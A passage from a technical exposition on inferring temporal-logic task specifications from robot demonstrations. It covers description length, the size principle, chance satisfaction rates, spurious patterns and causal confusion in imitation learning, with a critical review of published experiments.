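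The shortest consistent formula also depends on the vocabulary. We can keep the three successes and add one failure, ({p}, ∅, {w}, {d}), in which the robot crosses a wet floor just before delivering. If the learner may use X, F, ∧, ∨ and →, but not G or U, the shortest consistent formula is XX ¬w, which requires the run to have a third step and the floor to be dry at that step. If we add G to the vocabulary, the shortest becomes G ¬w, which requires the floor to be dry at every step. The two formulas classify many runs differently. The successful run ({p}, {d}) violates XX ¬w because it has only two steps, and a robot can satisfy XX ¬w while standing on a wet floor at every step but the third.

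New propositions have the same effect. If the designer records a signal that the robot sends whenever it marks a job complete, the formula "the signal eventually occurs" has two nodes and may be chosen over every formula about parcels and floors.

Which formula is shortest can even depend on how size is counted. Camacho and McIlraith count a negated proposition as one unit, so ¬w and p are the same size, whereas Neider and Gavran count the negation separately, so p is shorter.

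### How often learners recover the true formula

Researchers can test recovery by generating traces from a known formula and checking whether the learner returns an equivalent one. Most evaluations use an easier test, such as whether the learner finds any formula that fits the traces or whether its formula classifies new traces correctly.

A learned formula can classify new traces accurately and still be wrong. Camacho and McIlraith used a planning problem in which an agent assembles and ships five orders. They created four behaviours, each with its own fixed shipping sequence, and the learner had to distinguish one from the other three. Most of the learned formulas had size 3. One of them, under which order 5 stays unshipped until a certain number of stacks is available, classified the test runs perfectly. Camacho and McIlraith point out that such formulas are simpler conditions that happen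 to separate the target behaviour from the alternatives, given what the environment allows, and don't describe the behaviour itself.

In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues ran the largest recent test. Their program, BOLT, enumerates formulas up to size eight, then combines them with ∧ and ∨ to separate the examples. The benchmark has 15,595 tasks, most with 5, 20 or 100 traces of each label. A program solves a task if it returns any formula that separates the positive traces from the negative ones. BOLT solved 14,374 tasks (92%) within 60 seconds each, compared with 74% for the earlier program Scarlet. For most tasks a known formula generated the traces, but Bathie and colleagues don't report how often BOLT found it. They also compare the sizes of the formulas that different programs return, but caution that this makes little sense for one rival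 program, which uses fewer operators.

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, tested whether the learned formula was the expected one. They begin with an example in which two processes must not enter a critical section of code at the same time. Given one correct run, Neider and Gavran's program, Flie, can return a formula that requires only that the first process start at its first instruction. More correct runs would not rule this formula out, because the first process starts there in all of them.

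ATLAS lets the user constrain the form of the learned formula. For the two processes, a user can ask for a formula G φ in which φ has no temporal operators and the critical sections appear as often as possible. ATLAS then returns a formula meaning that the processes are never both in their critical sections.

Zhang and colleagues compared the programs on 138 problems with known answers. ATLAS received constraints written for each kind of problem. Flie received only the examples and listed formulas consistent with them until it reached an expected one or 180 seconds had passed. The table shows how many expected formulas each program found.

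| Task | Problems | Flie | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find safety and progress rules for two processes | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Find a rule for a voting machine | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Repair a robot arm's specification | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Weaken a rule that is too strict | 78 | 30 | 53 |

Flie found 35 of the 138 formulas, about 25%. It could keep listing formulas after its first answer, so the share of first answers that were right may be lower. ATLAS found 113, about 82%, but the constraints it was given already contained much of the answer. Zhang and colleagues built these problems to demonstrate constraints, so 25% isn't an estimate of Flie's success rate on problems in general. On another 485 problems, they gave neither program any constraints and measured only the time to the first consistent formula.

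Recovery can be worse when the recordings contain errors. Fahim and colleagues compared their method, which allows for faulty sensors, with two versions of Flie on ten cases with corrupted traces. No method returned a formula equivalent to the true one in any case. For a heating and cooling system, the true rule was that if the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four cases, their method instead returned the rule that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. In another case the true formula was F x, and all three methods returned x, which is one node shorter and requires x at the first step. The learners were also allowed to misclassify between 14% and 25% of the traces, which makes short formulas even easier to accept, so these results provide little evidence about learning from clean data.

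Results on clean samples are more encouraging. Neider and Gavran generated 192 samples from common patterns, each with about 5 to 500 random traces. To save time, one of their methods learns short formulas from small subsets of a sample and then combines them. They noticed that one of these short formulas was often the pattern that had generated the traces, though they don't say how often. Random traces quickly rule out formulas that fit by accident, but people demonstrating a task don't supply hundreds of random failures.

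### Description length for successes alone

Without negative examples, the shortest formula is too weak, and the strictest one lists the demonstrations. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, penalises both. It chooses the formula φ that minimises

L(φ) + L(D | φ),

where L(φ) is the number of bits needed to write the formula, and L(D | φ) is the number needed to write the demonstrations D for someone who already knows the formula.

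The second term is smaller for stricter formulas. Suppose the receiver knows the propositions and the length of each run. If φ accepts c traces of that length, the sender can number them and send the number of the one that occurred, which takes about log₂ c bits. A stricter formula accepts fewer traces, so this message is shorter.

For the parcel example, we can encode each node of a formula in four bits, which allows 16 symbols, enough for the constant `true`, the three propositions and their negations, and the eight operators. If the sender writes each operator before its arguments, the formula needs no brackets. Each step of a run has 2³ = 8 possible sets of propositions, so there are 4,096 traces of four steps and 512 of three. The formula `true` accepts all of them, so the three demonstrations take 12 + 9 + 12 = 33 bits. The intended formula accepts only 208 traces of four steps and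 44 of three, so under it the demonstrations take about 20.9 bits.

| Formula | Nodes | Bits for the formula | Bits for the runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 4 | 33.0 | 37.0 |
| G ¬w | 2 | 8 | 22.0 | 30.0 |
| F d | 2 | 8 | 32.6 | 40.6 |
| G(¬w ∧ F d) | 5 | 20 | 19.0 | 39.0 |
| F(p ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬w | 8 | 32 | 20.9 | 52.9 |
| a list of the three runs | 85 | 340 | 2.0 | 342.0 |

Neither the list nor `true` gives the shortest total description. The list leaves almost no bits to spend on encoding the runs, but it takes 340 bits to write. G ¬w takes four more bits to write than `true` and saves eleven on the runs, so its total is shorter. But G ¬w is still a poor answer, since a robot can satisfy it by standing still. The intended formula has a longer total than `true` because it is long and its requirements about parcels exclude relatively few traces beyond those that G ¬w already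 excludes.

More demonstrations help, because the first term stays the same while the second grows with each run. A four-step run takes 8 bits to encode under G ¬w and about 7.7 under the intended formula, which saves about 0.3 bits per run but takes 24 more bits to write. If all the demonstrations had four steps, the intended formula would first have the lower total at the 81st.

By then a different formula may be ahead. If the recordings always stop at a delivery, as the first three do, G(¬w ∧ F d) saves one bit per run compared with G ¬w. It takes 12 more bits to write, so it takes the lead at the 13th demonstration. It requires every run to end with a delivery, and it stays ahead of the intended formula until a demonstration ends differently. With many such demonstrations, the method makes the same mistake as a learner that always chooses the strictest formula.

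The choice of vocabulary still matters, but less as the data grow. Adding an operator for "a pickup, then a delivery" shortens the intended formula by a fixed number of bits, while the number of bits needed to encode the demonstrations keeps rising as more are added. With three demonstrations, this reduction can determine which formula is chosen.

### A test of description length

Angelina Göbl applied the principle to temporal formulas in a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples* (2023). For each target formula, Göbl's program generates traces that satisfy the formula, then draws 5,000 random formulas and adds all their subformulas. The program discards any formula that fails on at least one trace and ranks the rest by a combination of simplicity and strictness.

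The best-performing score for infinite, repeating traces was tested on the ten properties from Ehlers, Gavran and Neider's study. With 50 traces, the correct formula was among the five highest-ranked for six of the ten properties. This rose to seven with 100 traces and all ten with 1,000. The program was also tested on nine of the twelve patterns that Roy and colleagues used, and it found eight of the nine with 1,000 traces.

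Göbl concludes that the method needs far less data than the earlier ones, which were tested on 10,000 and 50,000 traces. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the earlier methods may have needed fewer traces than they were given. They also searched every formula within a limit and had to return one answer, whereas Göbl counts a success when the target ranks in the top five of a random pool. Finally, Göbl picked the best of several scores after trying them on the same properties. The thesis, a student project with nineteen targets, shows that the idea can work on common patterns, but not how reliably.

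The one pattern that the program missed even with 1,000 traces shows a weakness in the score. The target requires a to hold at every step and adds a condition on b and c, but all five top-ranked formulas were G a or equivalent to it. Göbl's strictness score is one minus the share of traces that a formula accepts, here among traces described by five steps. G a accepts 1/32 of these, so it already scores 0.97, and a stricter formula can score at most about 0.03 higher. In the two-part code, the extra condition would save bits on every trace, and with enough traces the total saving would exceed the extra bits needed to write the longer formula. Göbl's score doesn't multiply the saving by the number of traces, so more examples help only by eliminating candidates.

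Göbl's score and the parcel calculation also treat every sequence of propositions as equally likely, which implies that the floor has an even chance of being wet at each step. G ¬w did so well under that assumption because it accepts only one in sixteen of the possible four-step traces. In a building where most floors are dry, a robot moving at random would satisfy it most of the time.

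## Weighing a formula by how often chance satisfies it

A description-length score favors formulas that accept few traces. The same preference follows from probability theory, without any choice of encoding, if the demonstrator is equally likely to pick any successful run. The learner can then replace the number of accepted traces with the probability that a robot acting at random would succeed, which accounts for how the building works.

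### The size principle

Suppose every run has three steps and p and d are the only propositions, so there are 4³ = 64 traces. The formula *true* accepts all 64. F d rejects the 8 traces with no delivery and accepts the other 56. F(p ∧ F d) rejects the 8 traces with no pickup and the 12 with a pickup but no delivery at or after the first pickup, so it accepts 44.

If the demonstrator picks uniformly at random from the runs that satisfy the intended formula, a run with a pickup and a later delivery has probability 1/56 under F d and 1/44 under F(p ∧ F d). Each such run favours the stricter formula by 56/44, or about 1.27 to 1. Ten such runs favour it over F d by (56/44)¹⁰, or about 11 to 1, and over *true* by about 42 to 1.

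This is the size principle, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in the 1990s to model how people generalise from examples. It is a gradual version of the subset principle. A learner following the subset principle chooses F(p ∧ F d) after one demonstration, but under the size principle, prior beliefs matter for a while. If the learner initially considers F d 20 times as likely as F(p ∧ F d), then F(p ∧ F d) becomes the more likely formula only at the 13th demonstration. The size principle can also rank two formulas when neither is stricter than the other.

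The ratio depends on how the runs were collected. Suppose an inspector labels whatever ten runs a robot happens to make, and all ten pass and satisfy both formulas. Each formula then predicts those labels with certainty, so the labels favour neither. The size principle applies only if the intended formula influenced which runs the learner received, for example because someone discarded the failures.

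### From counting traces to the chance satisfaction rate

The ratio also stays at 1 if the two formulas are equivalent relative to the environment, in Roy and Huang's sense. In the dry building where the robot starts without a parcel, only eight three-step traces are feasible. Four contain a delivery, and in all four a pickup comes first. Each of these four traces has probability 1/4 under either formula, so no number of demonstrations favours one formula over the other.

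If the robot can also start with a parcel on board, three more feasible traces satisfy F d, but none of them satisfies F(p ∧ F d). The ratio becomes 7/4 per demonstration, and ten demonstrations favour the stricter formula by about 270 to 1. The ratio changes even if the recordings are identical in both cases, because it depends on how many other successes the demonstrator could have shown.

Counting feasible traces treats them all as equally easy to produce. The chance satisfaction rate is the probability that an agent acting at random in the environment satisfies a formula, so it gives more weight to runs that are more likely to occur. Suppose a robot acting at random stays off wet floors in 60% of its runs but delivers a parcel in only 1%. The delivery formula, F d, then has a much lower rate than G ¬w, the formula for staying off wet floors, although F d accepts far more of the possible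 traces. A delivery is therefore much stronger evidence of a goal than a run that avoids wet floors.

The rate depends on details that have little to do with the task, such as the length of the run and the list of actions. In the dry building, a robot that chooses evenly among its moves delivers in half of its three-step runs and fails to deliver in only about one in 50,000 of its twenty-step runs. A twenty-step demonstration therefore provides almost no evidence for F d, even if the robot goes straight to the door. If the robot has two commands that both mean "wait" when it is empty-handed, it waits more often when choosing at random, and its three-step delivery rate falls from 12/24 to 11/24.

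### The information-gain score

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the chance rate in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. Let q be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a formula φ, and r the formula's chance satisfaction rate. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies φ with probability q and behaves as randomly as that constraint allows. A run that satisfies φ is then q/r times as likely as it would be from a random agent, and a run that violates φ is (1 − q)/(1 − r) times as likely.

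There are nq runs of the first kind and n(1 − q) of the second. Multiplying their ratios and taking the logarithm gives the score:

n · [q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrated and chance success rates, a measure of how much the two differ. On its own, it would give a formula and its negation the same score. If a robot always delivers, its success rate on "make a delivery" is as far above chance as its success rate on "no deliveries" is below it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore rule out any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random agent would.

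When every demonstration satisfies φ, q is 1. The second term disappears, because 0 · ln 0 counts as 0, and the first becomes ln(1/r). The score is then

n · ln(1/r).

This is the logarithm of (1/r)ⁿ, so the score follows the size principle, with the chance rate in place of the number of traces. After three successful demonstrations, F d, with the chance rate of 1% given above, scores 13.8, and G ¬w, with a rate of 60%, scores 1.5. A formula that the environment guarantees has a rate of 1, so it scores 0 however many demonstrations it fits.

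The score also allows for failed demonstrations, so it can favor a wrong formula when there are none. Suppose that all ten demonstrations satisfy one formula with a chance rate of 50%, and nine satisfy another with a chance rate of 10%. The first formula scores 6.9 and the second 17.6. If every demonstration is a success, the one that violates the second formula rules it out, so the learner should discard any formula that a demonstration violates before comparing scores.

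### Why the strictest formula always wins

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that in a chain of ever weaker formulas that fit the same demonstrations, the strictest always has the highest score, though others may tie with it. With q fixed, the score rises as the chance rate falls. A random agent can't satisfy a stricter formula more often than a weaker one, because every run that satisfies the stricter one also satisfies the weaker one.

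The table applies this to the original three parcel demonstrations. It assumes the dry building and a robot that chooses with equal probability between its two possible starts and between its two moves at every step. Because the demonstrations differ in length, the score adds ln(1/r) for each one, where r is the rate for runs of that length.

| Formula | Rate, 3 steps | Rate, 4 steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
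| true, G ¬w | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬d U p | 7/8 | 15/16 | 0.26 |
| F d, F(p ∧ F d), the intended formula | 1/2 | 11/16 | 1.44 |
| G(d → ¬X true) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.67 |
| G(p → F d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.08 |
| G(¬w ∧ F d) ∧ F p | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4.16 |
| a list of the three runs | 1/8 | 1/8 | 6.24 |

The score solves one problem from the previous section, since G ¬w no longer scores higher than the intended formula. But the list of demonstrations does, because it makes the three runs 121 times as probable as the intended formula does. Another demonstration would rule out this list, but a list of all four runs would then score highest. Therefore, without a limit on the class of formulas, the learner overfits just as it does when it always chooses the strictest formula.

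A limit of eight nodes excludes the list but still allows G(¬w ∧ F d) ∧ F p, which the weighting favors over the intended formula by about 15 to 1. This formula requires a run to end at a delivery, as all three recordings do and random runs usually do not. The weighting also favors G(p → F d) over the intended formula, even though an idle robot satisfies it. A successful run of ({p}, {d}, {p}) would rule out both.

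A prior that favours short formulas is another protection. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) call good priors essential for avoiding overfitting. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) add a penalty equal to the size of the specification to a measure of how surprising the demonstrations are. This sum has the same form as minimum description length, but the surprise term depends on the environment and on a model of the demonstrator.

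### The gridworld test

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their score on the lava grid, which also had water and drying tiles. They supplied the rules about lava and recharging, and the robot had to learn the rule about drying off from five demonstrations.

The candidates came from a small grammar of rules about the four kinds of tile. After removing those that no run could satisfy, the researchers had 930. Some were plausible, while others were odd, such as a rule that the robot must be wet before entering lava.

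Computing a chance rate exactly can be slow, so the program used the chain result to avoid most of them. It arranged the candidates by strictness and worked from the strictest to the weakest. If a formula fitted no more demonstrations than one of its immediate stricter neighbours, it could not score higher than that neighbour, so the program skipped it. The program computed 172 rates instead of 930, and the whole search took about 95 seconds.

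The program recovered the intended rule exactly: after being in water, the robot must not recharge until it has visited a drying tile. This shows that the score can be used to find a rule that depends on past events from very few runs. But this was a single test, and the researchers supplied the other two requirements and a grammar that could express the missing one. With a larger grammar, more formulas with low chance rates would fit five runs by coincidence.

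Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain that the score also relies on a model of the demonstrator that is correct only if the environment is deterministic or the agent fixes its actions in advance. Otherwise, the model lets the agent's choices depend on future chance events. They tested it on one failed run in a windy grid, where the robot slipped with probability 1/32. That model ranked the true task below both of its alternatives and below *true*. A new model, in which the demonstrator chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far, made the true task more than three times as likely as any of those three.

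The new model does not always favour stricter formulas. In a test with six demonstrations, one of which failed because the robot could not dry off in time, the full task had a log-likelihood 27 above that of *true*. "Avoid lava" alone was 22 below *true*, although it is stricter and all the runs apparently satisfied it. The chain result therefore depends on the simpler model, which bases the likelihood of each successful run on its probability by chance.

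### Counting conjuncts instead of traces

Computing a chance rate requires a model of the environment. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues approximate the size principle without one. Their specifications join three kinds of requirement with ∧: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and orderings between subtasks. The N conjuncts of a formula can be true or false in 2ᴺ combinations, only one of which satisfies the formula. They treat these combinations as equally likely, so each extra conjunct doubles the likelihood of any demonstration that satisfies the whole formula.

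The approximation can be far off. In the three-step example, F p ∧ F d ∧ (¬d U p) accepts 35 of the 64 traces and F d accepts 56, so each demonstration that satisfies both favours the longer formula by 56/35, or 1.6 to 1, under even sampling. Counting conjuncts gives 4 to 1, because the longer formula has two more. After ten such demonstrations, the ratio is about 110 to 1 under even sampling and about a million to 1 by counting conjuncts.

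The count also depends on how the formula is written. Since ¬d U p already requires a pickup, removing F p leaves the meaning unchanged but halves the likelihood of every demonstration. If a task has four subtasks in a fixed order, the template includes all six pairwise orderings, although the three between neighbouring subtasks imply the others. These redundant orderings inflate the likelihood of demonstrations under formulas with long sequences.

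Even so, some reward for strictness helped. In one test, a simulated agent visited four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. Shah and colleagues compared their likelihood, which counts conjuncts, with one that treated all formulas fitting a demonstration equally, as in the inspector example. The equal treatment favoured simple formulas that captured little of the task. Counting conjuncts recovered the complete specification better, and the number of formulas that remained plausible fell as demonstrations accumulated.

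For the second test in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) used 71 demonstrations of people setting a table with up to eight pieces. They report that with one prior, the true specification was always among the five most probable. With another prior, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required people to place the fork before the spoon. All 71 demonstrations were acceptable, so the four that broke this rule prove that it was not a requirement. The method tolerates occasional violations, so it can mistake a common habit for a requirement even when some demonstrations contradict it.

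A robot that follows the extra rule will still set the table correctly, but a monitor that enforces the rule will reject acceptable work. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) acknowledge in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* that learning from demonstrations alone can over-constrain a task, and they also let the teacher judge the robot's own attempts.

### When demonstrators do not sample evenly

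All of these scores depend on an assumption about how demonstrators choose runs, and the parcel demonstrations do not look like even samples. Each contains exactly one pickup and one delivery, a form shared by only six of the 44 three-step traces that satisfy F(p ∧ F d). If ten traces were drawn evenly from those 44, the chance that all ten had this form would be about 1 in 450 million. Seeing ten such runs would therefore be good reason to doubt that the demonstrator was sampling evenly.

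People usually show a typical way of doing a task. For example, a demonstrator might accept any delivery but always start with the robot empty. These demonstrations mislead a learner that follows the subset principle, and the size principle also makes the learner more confident than it should be. Each run favours F(p ∧ F d) by 1.27 to 1, so after 100 runs the learner favours this wrong formula by about 30 billion to 1. The calculation counts each run as an independent draw, even though the later runs may repeat the first few exactly.

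Other demonstrators choose efficient runs, which share features that most random successes lack. The score then favours formulas that require those features, as it did with G(¬w ∧ F d) ∧ F p. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues instead model a demonstrator who prefers actions that make success more likely, so the learner can use a detour as evidence about the task.

An instructive demonstrator chooses runs that separate the intended formula from likely mistakes. One who means F d and expects the learner to consider F(p ∧ F d) would first show a delivery with no pickup before it. If the first run instead includes a pickup before the delivery, a learner that knows this strategy can rule out F d. The same run from a demonstrator who samples evenly would favour the stricter formula by only 1.27 to 1.

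People seem to adjust for this only partly. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested whether people follow the size principle when they generalise a property from examples. They followed it more often when told that the examples came from the set of things with the property, but still not consistently.

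## Coincidences among propositions in the demonstrations

When people demonstrate a task in their usual way, their runs share features that the task does not require. A formula describing such a feature can pass every test discussed so far, because the demonstrations trigger and satisfy it and a robot acting at random would rarely do so. But the demonstrator would accept a run that violates it. Shah and colleagues' rule that the fork goes down before the spoon is an example.

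These formulas usually appear in a specification as extra conjuncts. If φ is the intended formula and ψ describes a feature that all the demonstrations share, φ ∧ ψ also fits the demonstrations and is usually stricter than φ. A learner that prefers strict formulas will therefore add ψ whenever the size limit allows it.

### Four causes

Suppose someone records new demonstrations of the parcel task with four more propositions: e (the lift is on the ground floor), h (the robot is in the front hall), l (the robot is in a lit corridor) and o (the delivery door is open). Each formula in the table fits all the new demonstrations, but each for a different reason.

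| Cause | Formula | Why it fits | A success that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | G(p → e) | The lift happened to be on the ground floor at each pickup | A pickup while the lift is upstairs |
| Shared start | F(h ∧ F p) | Every run starts at the same dock, and the way to the shelf crosses the hall | A run that starts beside the shelf |
| Common cause | F(l ∧ F d) | The shortest corridor is also lit | A delivery during a power cut |
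| Missing proposition | G(d → o) | The recipient opens the door, and no sensor detects the recipient | The recipient takes the parcel through a hatch |

In the third row, the demonstrator chooses the corridor because it is short, and the building's managers light it because short routes get a lot of use. The lighting has no effect on the demonstrator's choice, but the two always occur together.

In the fourth row, the demonstrator wants someone to be there to take the parcel, but the resulting formula requires an open door instead. It wrongly forbids a delivery through the hatch, and it wrongly allows the robot to leave a parcel in an empty doorway if the wind has blown the door open.

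One recorded proposition can also make another redundant to the learner. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an agent that must take coffee to an office but can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine. A learner that looks for the smallest reward machine will find one that requires only the office visit. No feasible run can reveal that the coffee is missing, although sensor errors sometimes help by causing the office to be recorded without the coffee.

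Some methods treat repetition as evidence of a goal. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) takes situations that occur often in the demonstrations as sub-goals. It discards any that overlap with the starting states, which would remove the dock from the parcel task. The front hall could still be taken as a sub-goal, although the robot crosses it only because of where the dock is.

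### How many formulas fit by accident

Chance is the easiest of the four causes to measure. It is a case of the multiple testing problem: a test that rarely gives a false positive will still give many if someone applies it to enough hypotheses. Suppose that the task does not require candidate formula i, but that a successful run satisfies it with probability rᵢ. For something like the lift's position, which has nothing to do with the robot, this is about the same as the chance satisfaction rate. If the n demonstrations are independent, the candidate fits all of them with probability rᵢⁿ. The expected number of accidental fits is the sum over all candidates:

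Σᵢ rᵢⁿ.

If 1,000 unrelated candidate formulas each have a 0.5 chance of fitting any one demonstration, about 31 will fit all of the first five demonstrations and about 1 will fit all of the first ten. Each of the 31 would look convincing if it were the only formula tested, because the chance of fitting five demonstrations by accident is only 3%.

An expected number of 1 is still too high, because at least one candidate survives ten demonstrations with a probability of 62% if the candidates are independent. Reducing this probability to below 5% takes 15 demonstrations. At this rate, each thousandfold increase in the number of candidates requires only about ten more demonstrations.

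Candidates that are usually true are much harder to eliminate. If each of the 1,000 candidates holds in a given demonstration with probability 0.9, about 349 are expected to still fit after ten demonstrations, and it takes 66 demonstrations to bring the expected number below 1.

The sum is correct even if the candidates are related, but the accidental fits then come in clusters. If the 1,000 candidates with a rate of 0.5 form ten groups of 100, and the formulas within each group always agree on successful runs, the expected number of accidental fits after ten demonstrations is still about 1. But in 99% of cases no accidental formula survives, and in the remaining 1% at least 100 do.

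*Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) finds that when a miner tests rules one at a time, every rule can exceed the user's confidence threshold while the combined specification falls below it. For example, two rules that each hold in 90% of runs may hold together in only 80%. The paper compares this problem to multiple testing. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) uses random data sets to estimate how strong a miner's findings would look if the data contained no real patterns.

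### When more demonstrations do not help

The sum shrinks as n grows only because each new run could violate the formula. If every run starts at the same dock and has to cross the hall, each run satisfies F(h ∧ F p) with probability 1, so all n runs do too, however large n is. The same holds for the lit corridor as long as the demonstrator keeps choosing it and the lights stay on, and for the open door as long as recipients keep opening it.

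As with the size principle, more demonstrations can make the learner more confident in the wrong formula. They rule out chance as the explanation for a pattern, but they don't show whether the task requires the pattern or the demonstrator follows it out of habit.

Habits with exceptions are less of a problem. If the demonstrator takes another corridor in one run out of 20, then a set of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one exception. A learner that requires a formula to fit every demonstration will then reject the formula that describes the habit.

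Starting every recording's clock at zero can create a pattern between unrelated events. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2026) studied internet traffic recorded by 21 receivers on four continents, each with a clock that started at zero. One mined rule said that a packet with one type of header preceded a packet with another type by at most four seconds. When the rule was checked at each receiver separately, it accounted for 11.64% of the packets it was meant to explain. When the researchers merged the recordings on one time axis, the figure rose to 91.59%, because a packet on one continent could now count as preceding a packet on another. Shifting the clocks so that the recordings no longer overlapped brought it back to 11.64%. Merging more receivers without the shift would probably have made the false pattern look even stronger.

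### Comparing people who have a rule in mind with people who do not

A learner can find out which patterns a demonstrator intends by checking how often the same patterns occur when nobody intends them. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) does this for packing objects into a box. Its rules are spatial rather than temporal, such as "every blue object is north of every red one" or "every green object touches another green one", but the inference problem is the same.

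Their method has two steps:

1. Search through rules made of alternatives joined by "or", and keep those that every demonstration satisfies. Skip any rule that an already accepted one implies.
2. Estimate the probability that all the demonstrations would satisfy each rule unintentionally, using a baseline set of arrangements made without the specification. Keep the rule if this probability is below 0.05.

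The specification is the conjunction of the rules that remain. The program estimates the probability by taking the share of relevant objects in the baseline that satisfy the rule and raising it to the power of the number of relevant objects in the demonstrations.

Cuellar and colleagues tested the method on 35 people, who arranged objects on a screen, two to four in each of three colours. Participants first made five arrangements without instructions. They then saw eight examples that followed 12 hidden rules and made eight more arrangements, following whatever patterns they had noticed. They described the patterns in ordinary language, then learned the formal language and wrote a specification in it.

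Each baseline had 100 arrangements. For 20 participants these were random placements, and for the other 15 they came from the uninstructed arrangements the first group had made. The table shows the share of participants for whom each source included the hidden rules.

| Hidden rules | Inferred from demonstrations | Ordinary language | Written in the formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the colours (3 rules) | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
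| Objects touch others of their colour (3 rules) | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Objects fit into corners (3 rules) | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Objects stay inside the box (3 rules) | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

The program also produced one new arrangement from the inferred specification and one from the specification the participant had written. Participants agreed that the first matched the patterns in their demonstrations (p = 5.1 × 10⁻⁸) and disagreed that the second did (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷).

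This is good evidence that demonstrations contain rules that people follow but forget to mention. It is weaker evidence that the method leaves out rules people did not intend, because Cuellar and colleagues report how often the method found the 12 hidden rules but not how many others it inferred. The ratings can't show whether it added unintended rules either, because an arrangement that obeys an unnecessary rule will still match the participant's patterns.

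The 0.05 cutoff is also lenient for a search that checked about 49,000 candidates per participant. In the worst case, with every candidate unrelated to the task and right at the cutoff, about 2,450 would pass by accident. Most candidates are probably far from the cutoff. A broader search of about 470,000 candidates inferred exactly the same specification for every participant, which is some evidence that accidents were rare.

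Another weakness is that the calculation treats objects as independent, which Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. If two blue objects touch each other by chance 80% of the time, they will touch in all of eight demonstrations with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%. Touching is mutual, so each pair should count once, but the calculation counts each object separately. This gives 0.8¹⁶, or 3%, and the rule passes.

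The two baselines produced similar ratings (p = 0.87), and Cuellar and colleagues conclude that random placement is a reasonable substitute for human placement. With 35 people, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Random placement also reflects only chance, whereas placement by uninstructed people reflects both chance and habits, such as keeping objects inside the box. A human baseline can therefore remove habits that would be mistaken for rules if the baseline were random.

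For the parcel robot, the equivalent would be to ask the demonstrator to drive from the dock to the door with no parcel and no task. If the demonstrator takes the lit corridor anyway, taking it with a parcel is weak evidence about the task. This test wouldn't help with the open door, because recipients open it only when there is a delivery. That pattern comes from the task, but the learner describes it with the wrong proposition.

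### Causal confusion in imitation learning

The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions directly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the expert's behaviour well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and drives better. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a hazard on the road as a common cause of the expert's braking and the light coming on.

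De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's observations. All the learners predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on unseen demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. The paper also cites a driving experiment in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

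Testing on held-out demonstrations does not detect the problem, because they contain the same coincidence. This is also true for formulas, since F(l ∧ F d) will fit every held-out delivery through the lit corridor.

De Haan and colleagues addressed this by experiment. Each of n observed features may or may not influence the expert, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. They trained one network that could act on any subset of the features, then tried different subsets in the environment and compared the rewards. In the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find the right features. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these were simplified environments with a deliberately added distraction, and that the method needs access to the environment during training.

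The problem remains open. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) calls earlier solutions heuristic or specific to one environment, and Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. They also prove that more data cannot remove one form of it. In their setting, a small module learns from human takeovers how to correct a robot's existing controller. If the module receives the controller's proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action, and it then has to learn the human's whole behaviour from a few examples. To prevent this, they withhold that input.

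### Varying one proposition at a time

The most direct remedy is to change one suspected proposition while keeping everything else the same. If the demonstrator delivers a parcel through the usual corridor with the lights off, that single success rules out F(l ∧ F d), although successes alone cannot confirm that light is required.

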